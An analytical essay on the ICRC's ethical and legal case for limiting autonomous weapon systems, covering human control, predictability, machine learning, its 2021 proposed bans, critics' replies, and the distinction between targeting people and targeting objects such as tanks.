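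Limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates protect the link between the commander's intent and the outcome. The commander's knowledge at activation becomes less accurate over time, and a larger area contains more that the commander doesn't know about. The ICRC cites the anti-personnel mine as a warning, since it stays active indefinitely unless fitted with a device that destroys or disables it.

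The operating environment matters mainly because of the risk to civilians. The ICRC reports a suggestion that AWS may be more acceptable in the deep sea or in air defence at sea, because there are fewer civilians there and events are easier to predict. Some people also argue that the loss of human agency is less worrying in such places, but the absence of civilians alone does not support this, because the user has deliberated no more about the crew of a targeted boat. The setting helps preserve human agency only to the extent that it makes the outcome easier to foresee.

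Limits on the task have the weakest ethical basis. Some people distinguish defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles, from offensive ones that search for targets. Others reply that the distinction is unclear in practice and that an army may later use a defensive weapon to attack. The radar-hunting munition, for example, could defend a convoy or support an invasion. Missile defence is easier to justify because people may be too slow to do it themselves and because the target is an object, and neither reason depends on calling the weapon defensive.

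The ICRC considers the type of target perhaps the most important factor, because its concerns about agency, dignity and responsibility are most acute when a weapon targets people directly. Shortening the flight of a munition that targeted soldiers instead of radars would not address this concern, because the munition would still target people.

Supervision lets an operator decide not to fire even after activating the weapon. Because circumstances can change at any time, the ICRC sees a strong argument for constant supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Supervision requires a communication link, which may be impossible underwater. Intervening also takes time, and with some fast defensive weapons an operator can only prevent the next mistake. The ICRC's later technical report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), calls supervision and the ability to intervene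 and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements". The operator must know what is happening and have the time and means to act.

### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC's 2019 report draws on a round table with experts in civilian robotics and AI. It defines reliability as how consistently a system works as intended, without failures. Predictability concerns what the system will do in particular circumstances. A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if the user knows the process by which it works, and in the broad sense if the user knows what will result from activating it.

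The ICRC illustrates the difference between narrow and broad predictability with an anti-radar loitering munition. Such a weapon may always detect the right signal and never attack anything else, which makes it reliable, and predictable in the narrow sense. But its user still cannot foresee the particular strike or who will be nearby, so it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense.

The munition is equally reliable and equally well understood on both missions. Only its broad predictability differs, and this depends on how the army uses it. Better engineering therefore cannot replace limits on duration, area and environment. All AWS remain somewhat unpredictable because something in their surroundings triggers them.

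Even a perfectly predictable weapon could raise ethical concerns, depending on what the user can predict. Suppose the user knows that a weapon will attack every enemy soldier in an area and nobody else. The user has predicted what will happen to a class of people without considering any of them individually, and the weapon will not spare a soldier whom a person might have spared. The ICRC has this case in mind when it says that predictability does not resolve the ethical questions.

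Now suppose the user can also foresee that the munition will hit a particular truck outside the station at 3.42 tomorrow afternoon, with these four people aboard. A user who launches it knowing this has in effect chosen the target, as the user of a cruise missile does. The objection from agency largely disappears, except that it may be impossible to call off the strike after launch. So the ethical problem is that the user has not deliberated about the particular attack. Uncertainty matters because it usually prevents that deliberation.

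### Why machine learning is a special problem

Machine learning can make a weapon unpredictable in the narrow sense too. Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, but a machine-learning system derives its own model from data, and often neither developers nor users can tell how it reaches a result. In 2018 the ICRC was most worried about systems that keep learning after testing, because the tests no longer describe the system in use. If such a system selected targets, the link between human intent and the outcome would "effectively be severed".

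An opaque learning system poses a problem beyond the ordinary risk of error, because even an engineer may be unable to explain its strikes. An engineer can at least explain a strike by a simple radar-hunting munition, even if nobody can justify it.

Image recognition systems can make odd errors. The ICRC cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who altered a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier labelled it a rifle. A system that has learned from pictures of cats on chairs may label an empty chair a cat. Better systems may make fewer such mistakes, but that does not make the process easier to explain.

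The objection applies much more strongly to systems that keep learning than to those whose developers fix the model before testing. Testers can measure how often a fixed model fails, even if nobody can explain each failure, though the results may not hold in untested conditions. An opaque but well-tested munition on a ten-minute flight over open sea may have more foreseeable consequences than a simple one over the town. If the connection test is about consequences, it depends on the circumstances of use as well as the software, and "severed" overstates the case against opaque systems.

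### Three types of control

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) turned these ideas into practical measures. The report came from a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that included a workshop in June 2019. Its conclusions are the authors' own and not official ICRC positions.

They describe the ethical problem as distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. They propose three types of control to reduce the resulting unpredictability or compensate for it.

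- Control over the weapon's parameters restricts its targets, duration, area and effects, and can include a mechanism that shuts it down if it leaves the permitted area.
- Control over the environment keeps civilians and others away from the weapon, for example with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone for ships and aircraft.
- Control through human–machine interaction lets people supervise the weapon and intervene.

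The report's general requirement is that users have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment and exercise judgement and intent in specific attacks. This improves on the 2018 test because it separates what users need to know from what they need to decide. Someone who knows exactly what a weapon will do may still give the attack no thought, and someone who thinks hard about an attack may be relying on outdated information.

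The workshop participants applied the measures to fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every case. If an enemy might jam the communication link, for instance, the army would have to rely more on a narrow target profile and automatic shutdown. In the example, control at sea comes mainly from an exclusion zone and a ten-minute limit. Neither is realistic for a weapon operating over a town for two days, so control there would depend almost entirely on the supervisor.

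Boulanin and colleagues report that people supervise autonomous systems poorly because their attention wanders. They mention the American Patriot air defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. A commander in charge of the Patriots later asked how to stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

More staff might help. The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. If its warhead counts as a payload, a single munition would need three people, and a two-day mission would need several shifts. But the report acknowledges that adding people can also make it less clear who is responsible.

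### Where ethics demands more than law

The ICRC wrote in 2018 that the ethical considerations "very much parallel" the control that the law already requires, and that ethics and law may demand similar limits. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the law requires users to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects and able to limit them. The user of the munition over the town cannot meet this legal requirement without close supervision, because the expected harm to civilians depends on where the truck will be tomorrow.

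The mission at sea is probably lawful because the radar is a military objective by nature, no civilians are nearby and little can change in ten minutes. Boulanin and colleagues accept that weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances like these. Ethics could still require supervision, since a person watching through a camera could show mercy to a crew that the law allows them to attack.

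For attacks on objects, ethical concerns add most to the law's requirements for human control where the law is easiest to satisfy, though the concerns are often fairly weak in these cases. They would add much more for a weapon that targeted soldiers in an empty desert, especially if it could reliably recognise surrender. There would be no civilians to protect, but the concerns about agency and dignity would be at their strongest.

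Some experts at the 2019 workshop thought that sufficiently advanced weapons could one day overcome the legal difficulties, so that users would need less control during an attack. Others thought the law would always require people to make judgements about the context. If the first group is right, the law will require less human control as technology improves, and the case for keeping that control will rest increasingly on ethics.

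The ethical argument could also require far more than the ICRC asks for. Boulanin and colleagues note that a strict process-based approach would require a person to reason about every use of force. This would rule out almost all AWS, except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as missiles. It would rule out both missions in the example, since even the boats have crews. The ICRC asks only for a "sufficiently" close connection, which allows some loss of agency in order to be practical.

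### Whether the test needs a threshold

Critics can object that "human control" attracts support because it doesn't specify how much control is required. Puscas, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that the meaning and practical application of human control have been among the most contentious topics in the CCW talks. She also finds that people now widely regard the three types of control as practical limits on AWS. That is progress, but it doesn't settle how strict the limits should be. For example, two governments could both accept limits on duration when one means ten minutes and the other means two days.

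Attempts to make the idea more specific differ. *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, seeks a principled basis for meaningful human control and sketches parts of a possible new CCW protocol that would require it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier decisions cannot replace control during use, and that armies may need to design autonomous systems to operate at human speed and use them that way. Speed is useful to regulate because engineers can measure it, but limiting systems to human speed would conflict with the main military reason for automating missile defence, which is to react faster than people can.

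Another approach is to classify what the user does. Boulanin and colleagues adapt four levels from work by Daniele Amoroso and others:

1. The user deliberates about a target before every use of force.
2. The system lists targets and the user chooses among them.
3. The system selects a target and the user must approve the attack.
4. The system selects and attacks, but the user can veto or cancel the attack.

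The levels are clear in theory, but they do not measure how carefully users think. The paper warns that if users merely rubber-stamp the machine's choices, systems at the second and third levels may be AWS "masquerading as remote-controlled systems". A rule could require the user to press a button for approval, but someone would still have to judge whether the user had deliberated enough.

A numerical standard for reliability would help with some of these problems. Civilian aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. The ICRC thinks weapons should meet standards at least as strict as civilian ones, though it admits that deciding how reliable is reliable enough may be hard. But a reliability figure would not show whether the connection test had been met, because the munition could have the same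 failure rate on both missions.

No single time limit would work either, since ten minutes over a crowded market may be worse than a day over an empty sea. Needing judgement doesn't by itself make the test useless. Commanders have to apply the law of proportionality even though it sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm. But they know to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, while "sufficiently close" doesn't specify what to weigh.

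The ICRC's reasons for the test suggest that a commander should ask three questions instead. Can I justify this strike by its likely circumstances, and not only by the type of target? Are those circumstances likely to last until the weapon strikes? If they change, will someone notice in time to stop it? At sea, the commander can answer yes to the first two and may hardly need the third. Over the town, the answer to both is no, and only exceptionally good supervision could make up for that.

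These questions settle clear cases, but they are less help in judging a two-hour search along a rural road, or in choosing between two hours with a supervisor and twenty minutes without one. Commanders who want to use the weapon also have an incentive to answer in favor of using it. States could reduce that problem by agreeing on fixed limits for particular weapons and environments, such as a maximum search time for anti-radar munitions over land. The exact limit would be partly arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but compliance would be much easier to check than a commander's intent.

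## The 2021 position and its grounds

In 2018 the ICRC left states to decide how strict the limits on AWS should be. On 12 May 2021 it proposed its own limits, which its president, Peter Maurer, presented to diplomats in an online briefing. The ICRC called for two bans and for restrictions on all other AWS, and explained its reasons in a background paper.

| Recommendation | Ground in the position | Reasons in the background paper |
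|---|---|---|
| Ban AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | "notably because of their indiscriminate effects" | Users cannot limit the effects, judge whether an attack is lawful or explain it afterwards |
| Ban AWS designed or used to apply force against persons | "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity", and the IHL rules that protect civilians and combatants hors de combat | Loss of agency, responsibility and dignity; a person's legal status depends on context and can change quickly |
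| Restrict other AWS by type of target, by duration, area and scale, by situation of use, and through human supervision | Protecting civilians, upholding IHL and safeguarding humanity | Circumstances can change after activation, especially in towns |

The word "ethical" appears only in the ban on targeting people, where it comes before the reference to law. The words "designed or used" extend that ban to an army that uses an anti-vehicle weapon against people.

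In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer warned that if civilian buses were shaped like troop transports, a weapon might start striking every bus over a wide area while its user had no means of switching it off. He also asked who would spare injured soldiers if nobody was there to recognise that they were out of the fight. Both examples involve people whom the law protects. His main ethical point was that most people can agree an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies.

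### From "perhaps" to "should"

In 2018 the ICRC wrote that its ethical concerns could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel AWS. In 2021 it wrote that their use "should be ruled out". It had previously left open whether limits should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices, but was now "convinced" that they should be binding. New rules would offer certainty, clarify how existing law applies to AWS, and add to that law where it does not address ethical concerns. Maurer pointed out that states had restricted new weapons preventively before, including exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers more than a century later.

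The ICRC did not explain why it moved from "perhaps" in 2018 to "should" in 2021. The central ethical claim in its background paper is again that the concerns are "most acute" when a weapon targets people directly, and a footnote supports this by quoting the 2018 sentence that contains "perhaps precluding". The ethical premise is no stronger than before, so the firmer conclusion needs other support.

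Some of that support comes from the legal argument about people's changing status, which took up only a few lines in 2018. The ICRC also said that, apart from mines, armies did not yet use AWS to target people, and that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines was a precedent for excluding weapons that their victims set off.

The evidence about practice was already less clear than this suggests. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published the following week, quoted a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. According to the panel, armed drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters. The wording does not establish that any drone selected a person by itself. In any case, a weapon's absence from arsenals means that armies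 would give up little now under a ban, but it does not show that the weapon is wrong.

The ICRC also changed its reasons for objecting to unpredictable weapons. In 2018 it treated predictability partly as an ethical matter, because predictability connects the user's intent with the outcome. The 2021 background paper gives humanitarian and legal reasons for banning unpredictable AWS, but no ethical ones. Under the ban, people must be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. In 2018 the ICRC had insisted that a death needed a justification as well as a causal explanation. A weapon could therefore meet the 2021 requirement and still kill people whose deaths nobody could justify in the way the ICRC demanded in 2018.

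### Campaigners and critics respond

Campaigners welcomed the position, and some described it as broader than it was. The ICRC would allow many AWS under restrictions, but Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) opened by saying that the ICRC wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch thought the decision might mark a turning point, since states had adopted no arms treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's support. Stop Killer Robots observed in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* that the position provided a structure for a future treaty.

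Article 36 also valued the structure, noting that the French defence ministry's ethics committee had likewise separated unacceptable weapons from those that need regulation. It hoped a shared structure would help after years of people talking past each other.

Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021) quoted two specialists. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the German armed forces' university in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, considered the position nuanced and expected it to guide many states, but he predicted that the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The scope of the ICRC's ban does depend on what counts as "sufficiently" predictable, because the ICRC says that every AWS is unpredictable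 to some degree.

The supervision requirement was also likely to meet resistance. Defense One noted that General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, had doubted that any human could keep up with a drone swarm.

A workshop report from the Council of Delegates (2022), the assembly of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, described "significant support among many states and international experts" for the proposals. The ICRC belongs to the Movement, so this is not an independent assessment.

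The most detailed criticism in May 2021 came from Brian Cox, a law lecturer and former US Army legal adviser. His article *In Backing Future Autonomous Weapons Ban, the ICRC Appears Intent on Repeating Past Mistakes* (2021) accused the ICRC of preparing to bypass the CCW with a public campaign, as it had done over mines and cluster munitions. At the time, 164 states had joined the mine ban treaty and 110 the treaty on cluster munitions. Cox called both campaigns failures because neither ban had become customary law binding on all states. He expected rules agreed by consensus in the CCW to have more effect.

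This sets a very high standard for success. A treaty that binds 164 states is an achievement even if it does not bind the rest, and the CCW had produced no binding rules on AWS. Cox also inferred the ICRC's intentions from the publicity around the announcement, although the position itself supports work in the CCW.

Cox's other objection concerns the purpose of the law of war. The ICRC thinks the law exists to limit the effects of war for humanitarian reasons. Cox contrasted this with the US Defense Department's manual, which emphasises military necessity. Necessity justifies whatever is needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, unless the law prohibits it. Cox argued that, from that perspective, it is reasonable to develop AWS that kill enemy soldiers more effectively and keep one's own soldiers at a distance.

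The manual's definition cannot settle the matter, because a principle that permits whatever the law does not prohibit gives no guidance on what the law should prohibit. But Cox identified a practical problem for the ICRC, which is that a state that puts military necessity first may be unmoved by an appeal to humanity. The ICRC will have more success with such a state by showing that AWS endanger people whom the state already accepts it must spare.

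### The ethical argument rearranged

The short position uses the word "humanity" but not "dignity", "agency", "moral" or "responsibility". Maurer did not mention dignity in his speech either, although he ended with the "moral responsibilities" of people who fight and "our shared humanity". At the CCW's review conference in December, Maurer (2021) again put ethics in the title, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, and asked for the same two bans.

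"Humanity" is easier for diplomats to accept than "dignity". It can mean all human beings or humane treatment, and it is also a principle of IHL, so states can agree to safeguard it without agreeing on a moral theory. The choice also avoids a difficulty with arguments from dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* describes how people who want to ban AWS on this ground have struggled to agree on a feature that is unique to AWS, common to all of them, and always an offence against dignity. But "safeguard humanity" does not identify what is wrong with a particular weapon.

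The background paper is more specific and combines the three values of 2018 in a short argument. It says that people have moral agency and responsibilities, which weapons and software lack, however sophisticated. Preserving that agency requires "effective human deliberation". Without it, the ICRC writes, "it can be said" that nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the people affected.

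In 2018 the central idea was a link between the user's intent and the outcome, and the ICRC discussed responsibility in a separate chapter. The 2021 position rests mainly on deliberation. This makes the argument simpler and rightly places the fault with people who fail to think about whom they are attacking. It also gives states a basis for rules, since limits on area and duration can give commanders time and information to deliberate.

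The simpler argument is also more vulnerable, since enough deliberation would remove all three objections at once, even for a weapon that targets soldiers. The 2021 text does not explain when deliberation is effective or how specific it must be. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores directives that people would draw up before deploying autonomous systems, as a way to secure moral and legal responsibility. Such directives could reflect careful deliberation about types of situation. The ICRC leaves open whether that is enough for the people in a particular attack.

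The 2021 argument also omits the 2018 account of why responsibility matters, which was that people establish responsibility by giving reasons for what they do. The 2021 position mentions the need to explain why a weapon struck a particular person or object only in its legal discussion of unpredictable weapons, as a means of holding violators of IHL to account.

In 2018 the ICRC treated restraint as one step in its discussion of moral responsibility, but in 2021 it presented the loss of restraint as a harm in its own right. This argument supports a ban on targeting people in particular, because an operator can show mercy to a soldier but not to an incoming missile. The concern about lost deliberation can apply to any target.

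In 2021 the ICRC used a new phrase, writing that the use of AWS against people would amount to "death by algorithm" because it reduces human life to sensor data and machine processing. The operator of a remote-controlled drone also sees people as sensor data, but interprets the data and can decide not to fire. The phrase therefore expresses the concern about deliberation and restraint vividly but does not add to it.

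According to the background paper, "most agree" that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies. It cites states, the UN Secretary-General, campaigners and two open letters, whose signatories included 4,502 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics. These sources show that many informed people are worried, but they do not establish that most people are. The ICRC also concedes that those who share the concern do not always make clear whether it should rule out all AWS, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. The ICRC bases its proposed ban on the last category, which is the narrowest.

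### The legal argument beside it

The legal case against targeting people begins with the rules that protect civilians and combatants hors de combat. The ICRC argues that users of anti-personnel AWS would struggle to obey these rules because people can take part in hostilities, surrender or react to wounds in too many ways for a target profile to standardise. It adds that people's status can change after the commander activates the weapon and before it strikes.

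Suppose a commander knows there are twenty enemy soldiers in a valley and activates a weapon whose target profile is a person with a rifle. A farmer guarding goats with a rifle may match the profile, as may a soldier holding up a rifle to surrender it. An hour later, three of the soldiers may be lying wounded beside their weapons. The commander was right to judge them lawful targets at activation, but attacking them would now be unlawful.

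The problem of change depends on the problem of standardising. If the weapon could reliably recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier at the moment of the strike, a change in the soldier's status over the past hour would matter much less. If it cannot, even a delay of a few minutes may be too long. Much of the legal argument therefore depends on what sensors and software can do.

One part of the legal argument may not depend on the state of the technology. The ICRC writes that the rules call for legal assessments "by humans in the context of a specific attack". If the law requires a person to assess everyone the weapon will strike, better sensors could not satisfy it. But because the ICRC treats the attack as starting when the weapon is activated, a critic can reply that the commander makes the assessment then.

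The prohibition on denying quarter makes the problem more serious. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), which the ICRC cites among earlier expressions of concern, points out that parties may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that used against enemy troops weapons that cannot recognise surrender would come close to fighting on that basis.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations in which using an anti-personnel AWS would not pose a significant risk of violations, but it does not claim that every such use would be unlawful. It does consider some unpredictable AWS indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal.

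### Removing the ethics

Removing a ground can show how much it contributes. Suppose a government accepts the ICRC's account of the law but rejects everything it says about agency, responsibility and dignity.

The ICRC gives no ethical reasons for its proposed ban on unpredictable AWS, so the ban does not depend on the ethical case. Of the ICRC's proposals, this one would also change the law least, because customary IHL already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A treaty would mainly clarify which AWS fall under that prohibition.

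Most of the restrictions on other AWS are still justified too, because they help users keep their attacks lawful. The government would lose only the chance of mercy as a reason to supervise an attack that is almost certain to be lawful.

The case for banning the targeting of people becomes weaker but still stands. States can reasonably prohibit a whole category of weapon if lawful uses would be rare and unlawful ones hard to prevent. However, the ban would then be a precaution, and states would have to reconsider it if the evidence changed. For example, a government might use an autonomous gun to guard a fenced and clearly marked strip along a front line. The fence would keep civilians out but would not protect enemy soldiers who entered the strip and then tried to surrender. If engineers found a reliable way to recognise surrender and injury, the government would have good reason to ask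 for an exception.

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, which Sauer wrote with Elvira Rosert, warns of this weakness in arguments from distinction. A ban justified only on legal grounds would also protect able-bodied combatants, but just as a side effect, because it would be meant to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight.

### A weapon that never hits a protected person

Suppose the ethical premises remain but the legal problem is gone, because an AWS recognises civilians, surrender and wounds perfectly and never hits anyone the law protects.

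In an introduction to Cox's essay, the host of the Duke University blog that published it argued that special rules for AWS are unnecessary and even harmful if AWS comply with the law at least as well as a commander could expect of other weapons. Soldiers might lose respect for the law of war if it banned a weapon that clearly protected civilians better. This is right if compliance with existing law is all that matters, but the ICRC denies that on ethical grounds.

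Without the legal problem, the ICRC's stated ground for banning unpredictable AWS would no longer apply. The perfect weapon might run on software that nobody can explain, yet its effects would not be indiscriminate. The ICRC's 2018 argument would still apply, because the user's intent would have no clear connection with the deaths that followed. The ICRC gave only humanitarian and legal reasons in 2021 and so left out its best answer to this case, though the word "notably" allows for other grounds.

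The restrictions on other AWS would lose much of their purpose if the weapons never harmed civilians, because keeping them away from civilians would then achieve little. Limits on duration and area would still help the commander deliberate about a specific attack, which is one of the ICRC's reasons for them.

The ban on targeting people would rest entirely on ethics. The clearest reason to keep it is that human soldiers can show restraint. An autonomous weapon's attack may comply fully with international humanitarian law (IHL) and still kill a frightened conscript whom a human soldier would have let go. Someone who values mercy can consider that death a failure even though it is lawful.

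Concerns about agency and dignity also remain, but they are matters of degree, and a commander could reduce them by using the weapon for ten minutes against a group of soldiers already in view. This is also the case in which a ban would do the most harm, since soldiers with ordinary weapons would sometimes kill civilians whom the perfect AWS would spare. The ethical premises justify a strong reluctance to use such a weapon, but they do not by themselves justify the ICRC's move from "perhaps" to "should".

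The ban on targeting people is therefore the only recommendation that needs both legal and ethical grounds. The legal argument supports the ban only as long as weapons cannot reliably identify who may lawfully be attacked. If they ever can, the ban will have to rest on the ethical argument.

### Whether the two grounds are independent

Sharkey (2018) concluded that opponents of autonomous weapons would be wiser to combine several types of objection than to rely on dignity alone. The ICRC's 2021 position does this, so a government that doubts the moral argument can still support the ban for legal reasons, and vice versa. But combining arguments helps less if they share a weak premise.

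Heller (2023), a specialist in international law, argues that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. He finds this idea in moral critiques, such as the claim that a person who decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. He also finds it in legal critiques, such as the claim that machines can never comply with international humanitarian law because they lack human understanding and compassion. If the idea is mistaken, both kinds of critique fail.

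The ICRC avoids the versions Heller gives as examples. It does not ask soldiers to suffer, and it says that the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself, must comply with IHL. It objects that these users choose targets too generally and know too little about the eventual strike.

Part of Heller's challenge still stands. Like the user of an AWS, an officer who sends out a patrol does not choose whom it will shoot, and may know no more about the eventual targets. The ICRC accepts patrols because the soldiers in them deliberate and can hold fire. It has to explain why a machine's processing could never count in the same way, but in 2021 it only stated that machines lack moral agency regardless of their sophistication. This is a safe assumption about a munition that matches radar signals, but a ban meant to outlast improvements in technology requires it to be true of every possible machine,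 and that claim needs more defence.

Schwarz and Renic (2025) call their disagreements with Heller about the benefits and dangers of AWS substantial in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, their reply to him. They add that both sides start from a concern with the human in warfare and a commitment to restraint on the battlefield. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to achieve restraint. An army could program a weapon to hold fire in certain cases, for example against anyone running away, and this might save more soldiers than relying on the mercy of frightened troops. The ICRC would have to answer that a rule written in advance cannot respond to what nobody foresaw, which is also why it doubts that a target profile can capture whom the law protects.

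## The line between targeting people and targeting objects

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but would allow those that target objects with people inside. In 2021 it wrote that its ethical concerns apply to all autonomous weapons that "endanger human beings" and are most acute for those that target people directly. It contrasted these weapons with ones that attack "unmanned military objects such as missiles". That contrast leaves out autonomous weapons that attack tanks, warships or aircraft and kill the crew.

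In 2018 the ICRC noted that anti-materiel weapons can kill people inside vehicles, ships and buildings, and suggested that its ethical concerns might also limit the use of these weapons, depending on the danger to human life. The rules it proposed in 2021 have no such limit. They would confine other AWS to targets such as military objectives by nature, a category that includes both incoming missiles and crewed tanks. After the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the ICRC was still asking for a ban on systems that directly target humans, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

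### A tank and a rifleman

Suppose a commander sends two loitering munitions over the same five square kilometres of farmland for twenty minutes. One munition's target profile is a type of enemy tank with a crew of three, and the other's is a person carrying a rifle.

The loss of agency is similar, because the commander does not choose who will die in either attack. The main difference is that a human operator watching the rifleman through a camera might see that he is limping or very young and hold fire, whereas an operator watching a closed tank would see only armour. Automating the attack on the tank therefore removes less opportunity for mercy, although an operator might have seen the crew open the hatches and start to climb out.

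The argument from responsibility distinguishes the two cases a little more. With either munition, the commander can give only a general reason for the deaths, but that reason is stronger when the target is a tank. A working enemy tank near the front is dangerous whoever is inside, so a reason for attacking it when the commander activates the munition will probably still apply when the munition strikes. A man with a rifle may be an attacking soldier, a deserter or a farmer, and a reason for killing the soldier does not justify killing the others.

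The dignity argument does not support treating the attack on the tank more leniently than the attack on the rifleman. Nobody has considered any of the three crew members individually, and more people die. The ICRC wrote in 2021 of the dignity of people "targeted or affected", which clearly includes the crew.

If the ethical premises imply that the attack on the rifleman is wrong, they also count heavily against the attack on the tank. The arguments from agency and responsibility are somewhat weaker for the tank, but that attack kills more people.

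### How the law separates the two cases

International humanitarian law distinguishes targeting people from targeting objects much more clearly. In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC classes tanks as military objectives by nature, whose status rarely changes, and notes that such objects are usually easy to tell apart from civilian ones.

A person's status depends on facts that a sensor may be unable to detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who takes them for personal gain remains protected, but one who takes them to help the enemy may be a lawful target while doing so. Both might match the profile of a person carrying a rifle. In its 2019 policy note on targeting people, Article 36 similarly argued that detecting a firearm would not be enough to classify someone as a valid target, even combined with their clothing, gestures, height and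 location. If there is doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian, a protection that does not extend to tanks.

The legal contrast is incomplete because the crew's status can change while the tank's stays the same. If the crew wave a white shirt from the turret to surrender, they are hors de combat, but the tank is still a military objective. A munition that recognises only the tank's shape would kill the crew. The ICRC's 2025 paper discusses surrender only in connection with weapons aimed at people. The problem is probably less common with tanks, since a crew that wants to surrender can often get out, but it also affects AWS that the ICRC would allow.

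The legal argument depends on whether a target's status is stable. The status of many objects can change, so this argument also does not place the line exactly between people and objects. For example, an AWS targeting civilian trucks that soldiers have borrowed could hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. In 2025 the ICRC therefore asked states to restrict AWS to targets that are military objectives by nature.

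That restriction alone would prevent armies from using AWS to target people, because a person is not an object. If states adopted all of the ICRC's proposals, the separate ban on targeting people would hardly change which targets were lawful. The ban would matter legally if states accepted it but weakened the restrictions. Otherwise its main value is moral and symbolic, and the ICRC said in 2021 that the ban would draw "an important normative line". Only ethics can explain why targeting people deserves a separate ban, because the legal reasons for not targeting people with AWS also apply to borrowed trucks.

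### Ethical reasons for treating people differently

The ICRC's own reason for the distinction is that autonomous weapons aimed at people reduce human life to sensor data. A munition that targets tanks does not do this to the crew, because its software does not represent them. But it is doubtful that this treats them any better, since the commander knows that tanks have crews, and ignoring people can be as disrespectful as reducing them to data.

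Moral philosophers also distinguish harm that someone intends from harm that they only foresee. According to the doctrine of double effect, intended harm is harder to justify. Someone who attacks a tank can say that they aimed to destroy a weapon and would have succeeded just as well if the crew had escaped, but an attack on a rifleman is meant to disable the man himself.

A well-known objection to this defence comes from Philippa Foot's 1967 essay on the doctrine, in which she imagined cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They blow him up and claim that they foresaw his death but did not intend it. Foot thought this ridiculous, because blowing him up is too close to killing him. Firing a warhead into an occupied turret seems almost as close to killing the crew. Commanders may also want the crew dead, since trained soldiers can be harder to replace than tanks.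 And most people who accept the doctrine allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants intentionally, so the doctrine cannot easily explain why intending the rifleman's death is wrong.

A better defence of the distinction is that a crew can leave its tank. Once outside, they no longer match the munition's target profile, so it will not pursue them. This gives them a crude way to surrender that works even if nobody recognises it. If a weapon targets people carrying rifles, a rifleman can drop his, but he may still match the profile while he holds it up to hand it over. If the profile is simply a person, he has no way out. This difference between the two types of weapon is real, though it matters little if the munition strikes the tank without warning.

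Another reason, according to Article 36, is that target profiles of people can discriminate. It points to "signature strikes", in which drone operators attack groups of unidentified men for showing characteristics associated with terrorism. Critics argue that the categories behind these strikes leave civilian men of military age less protected than other civilians. People still intervene in each signature strike, but an AWS could apply a biased profile without anyone checking the result. Article 36 considers it especially hard to justify distinctions based on traits that people cannot easily change, such as sex. This problem does not arise with tanks, which have no sex, age or ethnicity. A government could also turn a weapon that recognises people against its own population, while a weapon that recognises only tanks would be of little use for that.

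Article 36 also worries that armies will clear people out of an area so that they can use AWS there. Anyone who remains may then have to show that they are not a lawful target, although the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. A weapon that responds only to tanks is much less likely to shift the burden of proof in this way.

These are good reasons to treat AWS that target people as a special category, but killing tank crews still raises ethical problems. Article 36 argued for the ban but said it would not be enough, because many of its own objections "equally apply" to anti-materiel weapons. It accepted that such weapons might be justifiable in limited circumstances, though nobody had yet defined those circumstances. It criticised a German army paper of October 2019 for suggesting that a ban on lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons*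 (2019) instead supports a treaty that combines such a ban with positive obligations to keep meaningful human control.

There is also a practical case for the line. A rule based on whether people are inside the target would be hard to apply because a sensor that recognises a tank may not detect whether it has a crew. A ban on using AWS against anything that normally carries people would cover warships, tanks and most military aircraft. States that already have such weapons would be unlikely to accept it. A rule based on the target profile is easier to check, at least for inspectors with access to the software.

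Even this rule has awkward cases. A soldier on a motorcycle is as exposed as one on foot, but an army could claim that its weapon targets the motorcycle. The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature would probably exclude that target, so the ban depends on that restriction. The practical argument justifies the line as a compromise. The ICRC could say so openly, but it would then have to accept that its ethical premises also count against attacks it is willing to permit.

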